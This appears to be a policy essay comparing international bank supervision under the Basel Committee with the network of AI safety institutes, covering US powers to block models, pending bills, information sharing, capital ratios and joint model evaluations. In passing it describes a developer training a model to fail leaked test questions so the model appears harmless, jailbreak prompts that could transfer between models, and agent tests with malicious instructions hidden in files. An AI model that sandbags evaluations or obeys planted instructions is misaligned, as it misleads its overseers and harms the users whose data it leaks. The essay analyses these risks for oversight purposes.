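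Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the government has not published the framework. It finalised the text in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished in September. In October, with the text still secret, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner could not establish, among other things, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This question has practical importance for the Network because the White House had asked developers in September to hold models back from UK AISI.

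The White House's informal authority over AI companies resembles the Bank of England's position before 1979 more closely than anything the institutes have. The companies depend on the American government for defence contracts, permission to export, and help with building power supplies and data centres, so officials can get a lot by asking. But the people who held the Bank's informal authority also supervised banks and sat on the Basel Committee, whereas the evaluators who represent the United States in the Network do not hold the White House's authority.

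The government also has one binding legal power, which Congress created for another purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and the department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Deliberate violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The office of Democratic Rep. Lieu says the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

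Export law can apply to a domestic product because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. A company that cannot tell which of its customers are foreign may have to block everyone until it gets a licence. This power is strong enough to stop a model, and officials have used it, but it is a poor basis for a safety standard. The department can restrict a model for reasons of national security or foreign policy, but not under a general duty to make models safe. The law also exempts most of these decisions from the court review that government agencies ordinarily face, whereas a bank that receives an order can get a hearing and an appeal. Export law also does little about open models already in circulation.

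The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls. CAISI is in the same department, but its evaluators cannot impose a licence requirement. They could report a danger they found, but someone else would decide whether to act on it.

### The accord and the auditors

In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it.

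The Force and the companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a statement the White House published on X. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

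These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and giving it little to do. The companies also write the minimum standards, so six developers could comply with six different standards.

British bank supervisors can require a bank to pay for a report on a problem they have chosen, by a firm they have nominated or approved. The bank must cooperate, and the supervisors receive the findings. Under the accord, by contrast, each AI company hires its own auditor. Such auditors may still be tough, as Resona's were in Japan in 2003, but Resona's auditors could point to accounting rules, and the government could act on the bad news.

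Missing a deadline would have some consequences. Companies that have just publicly promised the president something would not want to be the first to break their promise, and American consumer law penalises firms that mislead customers about their products. But neither reputational pressure nor consumer law would let an official order a particular audit or delay a particular model.

### Bills that would give someone the power

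Members of Congress have proposed several laws to change this, but the one with the widest support would do the least. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to put CAISI into law under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, compared with up to $10 million in 2026. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

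A statute would make the center harder for a later administration to abolish, but it would not make it a supervisor. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a related measure under which the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would oversee evaluations of American AI systems and those of competitors. A Senate bill by Todd Young, a Republican, co-sponsored by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would have the center develop testing standards that remain voluntary.

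The other bills would regulate developers. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organisations". The July text, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), is aimed at catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

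Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy have circulated a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

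| | House science committee bill | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a release | Nobody new | The government | The government, whose approval every covered model needs | The commerce secretary |
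| Sponsors | Both parties | Democrats | Democrats | Both parties |
| Stage | Passed by committee in June | Revised text | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a banking licence, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues see it as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the law would still change a good deal, because developers would know the rules and the government would have to base any refusal on them.

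Testing by private organisations would let the government draw on more experts than it could hire. But a verifier that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient. A regulator can discourage leniency by withdrawing licences from verifiers that miss obvious problems, but only if it can check their work. It would still need skilled evaluators, perhaps borrowed from CAISI, to do so.

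The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. This resembles the American practice of keeping examiners permanently at the largest banks. Such examiners see problems early, but they can also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, so full access would not by itself make AI evaluators more willing to challenge the companies. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from the finance professor David Beim, which found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks.

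The SAFE AI draft would change the American position in the Network more than the other bills would. It would let CAISI require developers to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. American officials who negotiated an international minimum standard could then apply it at home, as American bank supervisors did in 1989. The draft's sponsors also want civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

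A new law could also reduce officials' power to block a model. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is possible because officials currently rely on a broad export law and unwritten pressure, and a statute that sets out when they may block a model would give courts a basis for ruling against them in other cases.

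None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The Democrats' takeover of Congress in January may help. Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate commerce committee, backed voluntary standards earlier in the year but has since gone further. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her October plan for standards written by NIST and continuous testing by the government and outside groups. The plan has no legislative text yet, and its penalties are undecided.

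Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI draft quickly, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but if the president signed the draft in March 2027, developers would not face most of its requirements until September 2028.

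## How confidential information is shared

An official who can demand confidential information from a firm may not have the right to share it with a foreign counterpart. Bank supervisors now have legal channels for sharing such information, most of which their countries created after the Basel Committee began to meet. AI institutes, mainly the British and American ones, have also exchanged confidential information, but they depend on the developers' consent to do so.

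### How a bank supervisor passes on a secret

Suppose a British supervisor finds that a London bank with a subsidiary in Toronto has hidden large losses. The supervisor's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, and anyone who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years. However, British law allows them to disclose such information to certain listed bodies, including foreign bank supervisors. Supervisors in EU countries may sign an agreement to exchange information with an authority outside the EU only if that authority's secrecy rules are at least equivalent to their own.

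The Canadian supervisor then has to accept conditions. The Basel Committee's *Information Flows Between Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1990) lists the usual ones. The recipient may use the information only to supervise financial institutions and may not release it to officials who do other work. The law must keep the information confidential, except in a criminal prosecution. Where possible, the recipient should consult the sender before acting on it, since a sudden order to the Toronto subsidiary could reveal the losses in London. Each side must also be able to send information to the other, though they need not share the same details.

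These conditions protect the supervisors as well as the bank. A bank that expected its confidential information to reach the tax office would tell its supervisor less. Courts can sometimes order supervisors to give evidence in civil cases. The Committee suggested that supervisors warn the judge that foreign colleagues would then stop sending them information.

None of this obliges the British supervisor to call Toronto. The law gives permission, and the supervisor decides whether to use it.

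### The Concordat and the secrecy laws

The 1975 Concordat divided the supervision of banks' foreign offices by type of office and type of risk. A bank is solvent if it owns more than it owes, and liquid if it has the cash to pay what is due. A branch is part of its parent bank, so the home authority was responsible for its solvency. The host authority took the lead on its liquidity because it was in the same country as the branch and knew the local money market. The Committee changed one of these assignments in 1983.

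| Foreign office | Solvency, 1975 | Solvency, 1983 | Liquidity, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Mainly home | Mainly home | Mainly host |
| Subsidiary | Mainly host | Home and host jointly | Mainly host |
| Joint venture of several owners | Mainly host | Normally host | Mainly host |

Under this division, each authority needed information the other held. The Committee suggested that host authorities send home authorities copies of banks' reports, that home authorities inspect their banks' offices abroad, or that host authorities inspect those offices for them. It acknowledged that bank secrecy laws in host countries often made such transfers impossible. Many members wanted those laws changed over time, and the Committee promised that the transfers would never be directed at individual customers.

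The catalogue entry for the Basel Committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat, gives 28 September 1975 as the publication date, but the public did not see the text for more than five years. Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981), a set of conference papers, reproduces it with a note that the Committee's chairman, Peter Cooke, released it in March 1981. Blunden (1977), in *International co-operation in banking supervision*, had already described its substance, the division of responsibilities, in a talk to bankers in Stockholm. The members seem to have guarded their agreement less closely than information about particular banks.

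Supervisors at first shared news about banks informally. Blunden said that some were not free to talk, but that others found it much easier to pass on unconfirmed reports to people they knew well. A small group of banks centred on the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud collapsed in 1976, and he said that supervisors in four countries dealt with it smoothly because of relationships they had formed at Basel. Blunden chaired the Committee at the time, so he was judging his own work.

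By the time of his talk, several countries had taken legal powers to pass supervisory information abroad or were about to. A European directive of December 1977 bound bank supervisors to professional secrecy and allowed them to exchange information with each other. Britain put similar rules into its Banking Act 1979. A second directive, in 1983, gave EEC members until July 1985 to remove legal obstacles to the exchanges needed for consolidated supervision. The Committee therefore began with few legal channels for sharing information, and its members' requests may have helped to create the later ones.

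### A holding company in Luxembourg

The Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano failed in 1982, along with its Luxembourg subsidiary, Banco Ambrosiano Holdings. Neither country had supervised the subsidiary, partly because it was technically a holding company and not a bank, according to *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Better ways to share confidential information would not have been enough, because no supervisor was responsible for collecting it.

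The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the 1975 text. Home authorities were to ensure that any holding company within a banking group was adequately supervised, or forbid the bank to operate it. If a host authority could not supervise an office properly, the home authority was to step in or discourage the bank from keeping it open. The Committee also told home and host authorities to inform each other of serious problems.

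It is unclear how much secrecy laws still hindered supervisors. Most of the Committee members the GAO interviewed did not consider them a significant obstacle, but the BIS's *Exchanges of Information Between Banking and Securities Supervisors* (1990) reported that laws or administrative practices still impeded information sharing in a number of countries. Both may be right, because secrecy laws mainly protected customers' names and deposits, while supervisors could usually discuss a bank's managers and controls. Most major banking centres had also relaxed their laws by 1990. The remaining obstacles were most useful to banks that chose their home country for its secrecy.

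### BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was such a bank, with about $20 billion of assets and operations in 69 countries. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were chartered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and it ran much of its business from London. Until the late 1980s it also had two auditors, so no outsider saw the whole group. Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a "college" in 1988 to coordinate their work on it, and others joined later.

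The Federal Reserve wanted to know whether BCCI secretly controlled First American, an American banking group. Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor (1991), in *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*, told Congress that they had asked the authorities in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, where BCCI was legally based. The Luxembourg regulator had difficulty obtaining the information, and the Cayman regulators replied that they had no relevant records.

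In spring 1990 BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England about large losses and evidence of fraud. According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's 1992 report on BCCI, the Bank withheld information about the size of BCCI's loans against First American's shares, although the Federal Reserve had asked for it. The Bank was trying to protect a plan to restructure BCCI and to prevent a run. The Senate report says that withholding the information delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. The Federal Reserve eventually got its lead from a New York prosecutor.

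This is evidence against the idea that trust or legal channels are enough. The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve had sat together on the Basel Committee for fifteen years, and the British Banking Act 1987 allowed disclosure to foreign supervisors, but in 1990 the Bank of England had a reason to withhold information. When it decided to close BCCI in July 1991, it wanted help, and the Federal Reserve sent senior officials to a special unit in London. By the day after the main seizure, 18 countries had closed or restricted BCCI's operations. Corrigan and colleagues reported virtually no adverse effects on American markets.

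The Committee had anticipated part of the problem in its 1990 supplement to the Concordat. It asked home authorities to confide in host authorities even in sensitive cases, but conceded that they could not always be expected to share news that might hinder a troubled bank's recovery. It also told host authorities to check that the home authority had no objection before licensing a foreign bank, and to report suspected problems without being asked.

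After BCCI collapsed, the members turned some of this advice into the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992). The standards required every international bank to have a home authority capable of supervising the whole group. Both home and host authorities had to consent before a bank opened an office abroad, and the home authority had to be able to gather information from that office. If a country did not meet these standards, host authorities could keep its banks out. Governments now had a reason to change bank secrecy laws, which requests from fellow supervisors had not given them, because keeping those laws could harm their own banks.

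The Basel Committee decided that it could not write a minimum standard for sharing information between supervisors, and that sharing would continue case by case. In 1994 the GAO's *International Banking* still described coordination across borders as "purely voluntary". The Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) found that secrecy laws remained an obstacle in some places. It proposed conditions under which home supervisors could see depositors' names in exceptional cases, and let a host supervisor refuse if it had good cause to doubt that the information would stay with supervisors. The current principle, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 3* (2024), requires arrangements for cooperation with foreign supervisors but allows those arrangements to be informal.

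### What the institutes may pass on

The institutes already have the first part of such a system, the duty of secrecy. American officials who disclose a company's trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and British civil servants must also keep companies' information confidential. But the institutes lack a law that names foreign institutes as permitted recipients and sets the conditions for sharing. They depend on agreements with the developers, which can cover foreign partners only if the developers consent.

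When NIST announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it said the American institute would give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British partner, UK AISI. NIST did not publish the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell which findings the American institute could share with UK AISI without the companies' permission. Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI promised more sharing of technical information with UK AISI but was not legally binding. A developer can refuse an exchange that would embarrass it, even if it agrees to others that help it fix a model.

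The EU's AI Office is better placed to share confidential information. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange it with regulatory authorities outside the EU with which it has an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This resembles the exception that lets the British supervisor call its counterpart in Toronto. However, neither UK AISI nor CAISI, the Network's two most active testers, is a regulator, so the AI Office might need another legal basis to share confidential information with them.

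The rule that recipients may use information only for supervision would also be hard to copy. UK AISI's parent ministry promotes the British technology industry, and CAISI's parent department promotes American exports. If the Korean institute sent CAISI a worrying result about a Korean model, it would want to be sure that other officials in the department could not use the result in a trade dispute. The governments could ban such use in an agreement, but that promise is easier to believe from a bank supervisor because it has a separate legal identity.

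### The joint tests of 2024 and what followed

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models and to carry out at least one joint test. That autumn, the two countries' AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They ran separate but complementary tests, gave their findings to the developers before each model's release, and published joint reports afterwards, in November and December.

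The o1 report illustrates what evaluators can gain by seeing each other's work. The American institute gave the model 40 publicly available hacking challenges, and it solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private. o1 solved 36% of those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, while the best comparison model solved 46%. Two institutes that shared the private challenges could examine them to learn why the results differed, which an outsider could not do.

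These tests are good evidence that two governments could handle an unreleased model together when its developer agreed, but weak evidence that the Network could do the same. The Network's first joint exercise, also in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could already download, so the members had no model to keep secret.

Both institutes continued to receive confidential access. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day, and that UK AISI had received prototypes of safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic described similar work with both. But it is unclear from the companies' accounts how much the institutes told each other, since each may have reported to the developer separately.

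In September 2026, UK AISI went 17 days without new American models. By then, access had become a matter for the White House. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The members have shared general knowledge more freely, such as their published guidance on testing.

### A proposal for sorting the secrets

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what the two institutes should share with the Network. An official would first ask whether the information could include a developer's sensitive or proprietary material, then whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. The institutes would share the information if both answers are no and withhold it for now if either is yes. They would decide uncertain cases individually.

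| Category | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons in running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | The whole Network |
| "Gray area" | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once a model is public | Decided case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results and model access before release, reports of cyber incidents at developers, model weights | Perhaps individual trusted allies |

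(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.)

Thurnherr sees three benefits for Britain and the United States from sharing information. Shared standards would spare their companies conflicting demands from different countries, openness would make their institutes more credible, and other members could take on some of the research. The main risks are that leaks would help competitors or attackers, and that developers would stop cooperating. Sharing also takes staff time. If every institute copied the same methods, all of them might miss the same danger.

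The categories are weak on timing, because a test result moves from "high trust" to the "gray area" on the day the developer releases the model. Kenya or Singapore might learn about a dangerous flaw only when their citizens could already use the model. Basel's home authorities also kept some bad news from host authorities, but the Committee at least asked them to be ready to share it.

Thurnherr sorts information mostly by its content, whereas banking law also considers who will receive it and what they may do with it. An early test result could be too sensitive to send to ten institutes with unknown rules, but safe enough to send to three that had accepted the same legal duties. The categories could then change as more members passed suitable laws. They would also change if Britain or the United States gave its institute the power to demand access, because, as Thurnherr notes, the institute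 would then depend less on the companies' goodwill.

### Whether AI secrets are harder to keep

Rivals can do more with an AI developer's secrets than with a bank's. Hearing about a competitor's bad loans may help a bank win some of that competitor's customers, but a developer that learns how a rival trained its best model can use the same method.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a test loses value once developers know the questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can answer 40 of them. If half the questions leak into its training data and it learns those answers, it will score about 70 instead of 40. A developer that wanted the model to look harmless could instead train it to fail the leaked questions, which would lower its score to about 20.

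Some findings are also dangerous in themselves. To show that a model will help with a biological weapon, an evaluator may have to record the prompts that got past its safeguards, and those prompts might work on other models. The developer can fix its own service, but not copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

Each additional institute that receives a secret raises the risk of a leak. If every institute independently had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. The real figures are unknown, and institutes with better security add less risk.

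Military interest creates another barrier. Bank supervisors' files are confidential but seldom classified, unlike the American government's assessments of AI models' hacking abilities. An evaluator can discuss classified results with a colleague, however competent and discreet, only if that colleague has security clearance and their governments have agreed to exchange such material.

Bank data were also commercially sensitive. News that a bank was in trouble could start a run, as the Bank of England feared with BCCI. Supervisors still shared such news in the 1970s, when their legal protection was incomplete. The commercial value of AI secrets is therefore a poor reason for the institutes to share nothing.

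Attack methods may stay dangerous for years, while most news about a failing bank is harmless once the bank has closed. But evaluators can often warn others without revealing the method. UK AISI could tell the Network that a model's safeguards against biological misuse had failed, and advise members to keep the model out of public services, without sending the prompts that defeated the safeguards. Bank supervisors made a similar compromise when they discussed a bank's management and controls but left out its customers' names.

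### Exchanges that leave no record

The public usually hears nothing when supervisors share confidential information successfully. For example, a bank may quietly raise capital after a supervisor makes a call, and no inquiry follows. People know what the Bank of England withheld in 1990 because BCCI collapsed and American senators investigated. Accounts of successes, such as Blunden's, tend to come from people who took part. Failures are therefore probably overrepresented in the historical record, and historians cannot tell how often supervisors shared what they should have.

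Even official investigators have had trouble getting information. The Federal Reserve gave the GAO only selected Committee papers and no minutes, and the GAO could not attend the supervisors' 1984 conference. In July 1991 a British MP asked for the report on BCCI that the college of supervisors had commissioned from its auditors. The Chancellor, Norman Lamont, refused because the Banking Act prevented disclosure except in exceptional circumstances (Hansard, 1991).

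The same applies to the institutes. Reporters noticed when UK AISI lost access to American models, but they probably wouldn't notice if a British evaluator warned a Japanese colleague about a flaw and the developer fixed it. So the lack of public examples since 2024 is only weak evidence that the institutes have stopped sharing.

The GAO concluded in 1986 that the Committee could publish its general principles and summaries of its work without revealing anything about particular banks. The Network could likewise publish its rules for exchanging confidential information, with yearly counts of how many requests members made and how many were refused.

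## Measuring bank capital and measuring AI risk

An institute that receives another's test result still has to know how to interpret it. Bank supervisors solved this problem for capital in 1988 by agreeing on a ratio simple enough to calculate by hand. The AI institutes have run joint tests since 2024 and know a good deal about why their results differ, but they have not agreed on a measure for which they could set a minimum.

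### A capital ratio worked out

Suppose a bank has $400 million of assets, divided equally among four kinds.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $100 million | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to other banks | $100 million | 20% | $20 million |
| Home mortgages | $100 million | 50% | $50 million |
| Loans to companies | $100 million | 100% | $100 million |
| Total | $400 million | | $170 million |

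The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the text of the Accord, requires the bank to hold capital of at least 8% of $170 million, or $13.6 million. At least half of that, $6.8 million, must be core capital, which consists of shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest can be supplementary capital, such as some long-term debt that the bank repays only after paying its other creditors.

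The requirement is only 3.4% of the bank's total assets. The bank would need $32 million of capital if it held only company loans and none if it held only government bonds. A plain ratio of capital to total assets would require the same amount in both cases, and the Committee did not want to discourage banks from holding safe assets.

Weighting also let the Committee cover promises that do not appear among a bank's assets. If a bank promises to lend a company $100 million at any time in the next two years, the bank counts half of that amount as a loan and needs $4 million of capital. A promise that lasts a year or less requires no capital.

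Supervisors could use the ratio quickly because most of the data already existed. Banks in every member country published audited accounts that showed equity and disclosed reserves. Where the accounts lacked a detail, such as the time left on a loan to a foreign bank, supervisors could demand it. This gave them one number per bank, which an official in Tokyo could compare with one from Frankfurt.

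Another advantage of the ratio is that capital and losses are both amounts of money, so nobody has to convert the measure into harm. A bank with $13.6 million of capital can lose $13.6 million before its depositors and other creditors lose anything.

### How the members settled the weights and the 8%

The Committee worked for 13 years without this ratio, and its members reached the final version as much by bargaining as by calculation. They used only five weights (0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%) and admitted that choosing among them involved "broad-brush judgements".

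The Basel Committee changed several weights between its December 1987 draft and the final text, according to its July 1988 note to editors, *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*. The draft gave the 50% weight only to mortgages on homes that the borrower lived in. The Committee extended the weight to rented housing because relatively few people owned their homes in some member countries.

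Banking associations in every G10 country also asked for a line between safer and riskier countries. The Committee counted as safer the members of the OECD, which were mostly rich countries, and a few others with special lending arrangements with the International Monetary Fund. It described such a line as "clearly defined, albeit arbitrary". For a two-year loan of $100 million, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital if the borrower was a bank in Turkey, an OECD member, but $8 million if the borrower was a bank in Singapore, which was outside the OECD.

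Members made similar compromises over what counted as capital. Japanese banks held many shares that were now worth far more than when they bought them long ago. The Committee let each country decide whether its banks could count 45% of such gains as supplementary capital. One member, unnamed in the Accord, thought that only core capital should count and said it would keep pressing for a change. Another footnote records that a member wanted a lower weight on other loans secured by property.

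The Committee kept the 8% minimum unchanged after the consultation. It justified the figure as consistent with sound and comparable ratios over time, but did not estimate how often a bank with 8% would fail. The American and British authorities had agreed on their own definition of capital before the Committee set the 8% minimum, and the members eased the transition with an interim minimum of 7.25% at the end of 1990.

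Even the finished rule left supervisors some discretion. A supervisor could assign government bonds a weight of 10%, and the bank in the example would then have $180 million of risk-weighted assets and need $14.4 million of capital. The Committee expected such differences to have a negligible effect on the overall ratios.

Basel officials agreed on a partly arbitrary number for bank capital because everyone could calculate it and the large countries could accept the result. The AI safety institutes would not need a perfect scientific derivation for a threshold either, but they would need a measure that everyone could calculate.

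### What happened once banks aimed at the ratio

Charles Goodhart, who later wrote the Committee's history, said in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and the 1988 ratio became a good example.

Every company loan had a weight of 100%, so a bank could replace safe loans with risky ones, earn more interest and report the same capital ratio. Banks also wrote many credit lines for 364 days because lines shorter than a year required no capital.

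Basel II then allowed large banks to estimate the risk of their own loans. A bank could now hold less capital against a strong company than against a weak one. But two banks could also reach different estimates for the same company, which the fixed weights had made almost impossible.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) later measured how far apart these answers were. Thirty-two large international banks assessed the same benchmark portfolios of governments, banks and companies, estimating how likely each borrower was to default and what share of the loan the bank would then lose. If one bank puts the chance of default at 1% and the loss at 40%, it expects to lose $0.40 on a $100 loan. A bank that puts the chance at 2% expects to lose $0.80, and the rules will generally require it to hold more capital.

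The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about the level of risk. For a bank with a true ratio of 10%, the outliers' methods could produce a reported ratio as low as 8% or as high as 12%. Most banks were closer together. They agreed most about companies and least about governments, partly because governments default so rarely that there is little evidence for estimating their risk.

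A bank with $10 million of capital and $100 million of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. If a cautious method measures the same assets as $125 million, the ratio is 8%, the 1988 minimum. If a generous method measures them as $83 million, the ratio is about 12%. The choice of method would therefore determine whether a supervisor worried about the bank.

Supervisors caused part of the variation. For the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), 15 banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical trades. About a quarter of the variation on a diversified portfolio came from multipliers, often unpublished, that supervisors had imposed to make banks hold more capital. A strict supervisor therefore made its banks look riskier than identical banks elsewhere.

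The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) extended the work on loans with data from 35 banks. A quarter of a century after the Accord, banks with large staffs and decades of data could still differ by a fifth in either direction when they measured the same thing, so it would be unfair to expect AI institutes to do much better.

### The first joint test

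The AI institutes' first attempt had a similar design. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results separately for each institute.

| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
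|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics problems, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension, some questions unanswerable | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores at first differed by more than five points, although all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After exchanging code and transcripts, they found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A response cut off before the final answer gets no credit, even if the reasoning up to that point is correct.

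A gap of a few percentage points in scores can mean a large relative difference in failures. Singapore's institute first found that the model got 10.1% of the problems wrong, while the American one found 3.6%. In a test of whether the model refuses to help a poisoner, the same results would mean that one institute had reported almost three times as many failures as the other.

The reading scores differed because the Americans had written detailed instructions and asked the model to reason, while the British and Singaporeans had used basic instructions. Debugging could not remove this difference. Neither method was wrong, since detailed instructions reveal more of what a model can do and basic ones may be closer to how people use it. The result depends partly on how hard the authority tries, as it does with the supervisors' multipliers.

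The American reading score was 13% higher than the British one in relative terms, a smaller gap than the one between the outlying banks, at 8% and 12%. But three institutes are a small sample, and the benchmarks had definite answers and were so easy that they hardly distinguished between strong models. Still, the comparison suggests that AI tests are not hopelessly inconsistent.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

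In February 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held their second exercise, testing two models that anyone could download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, producing 6,000 new prompts. The exercise covered ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili.

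Singapore ran the language tests for everyone, so the exercise compared languages and graders more than it compared institutes. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked its grades. The automatic grades looked broadly similar across languages, but the human reviewers found errors in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. Even reviewers working in the same language interpreted the grading rules differently.

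Britain ran the cyber tests, which used a public set of hacking challenges called Cybench and a private set from France and recorded more than 130,000 attempts in total. Japan and South Korea translated the challenges to see whether the language affected the model's skill. This time the members agreed on the instructions to the model before they started, and spent less time afterwards working out why their results differed.

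*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from nine of the Network's ten members. The United States is absent, although it had helped analyse the cyber results.

### Agents that fail safely

The third exercise, which the European Commission announced in July 2025, tested AI agents, systems in which a model plans its own steps and uses tools such as email or a command line. The same nine members took part, again without the United States. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls this exercise the Network's largest test to date.

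Singapore led a part of the joint testing exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, some were innocent but came with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, and some were vague enough that a careless agent could send private information to the wrong person. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

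| | Model A, larger and closed | Model B, smaller and open |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tasks handled safely | 46% | 23% |
| Lowest language | 33% | 14% |
| Highest language | 57% | 35% |

Differences in pass rates between languages may be due to chance. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 50% has a margin of error of about eight points in either direction, and Singapore ran each test only once. The results also depend on how people count, as Model A's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's part of the document and 60% in France's.

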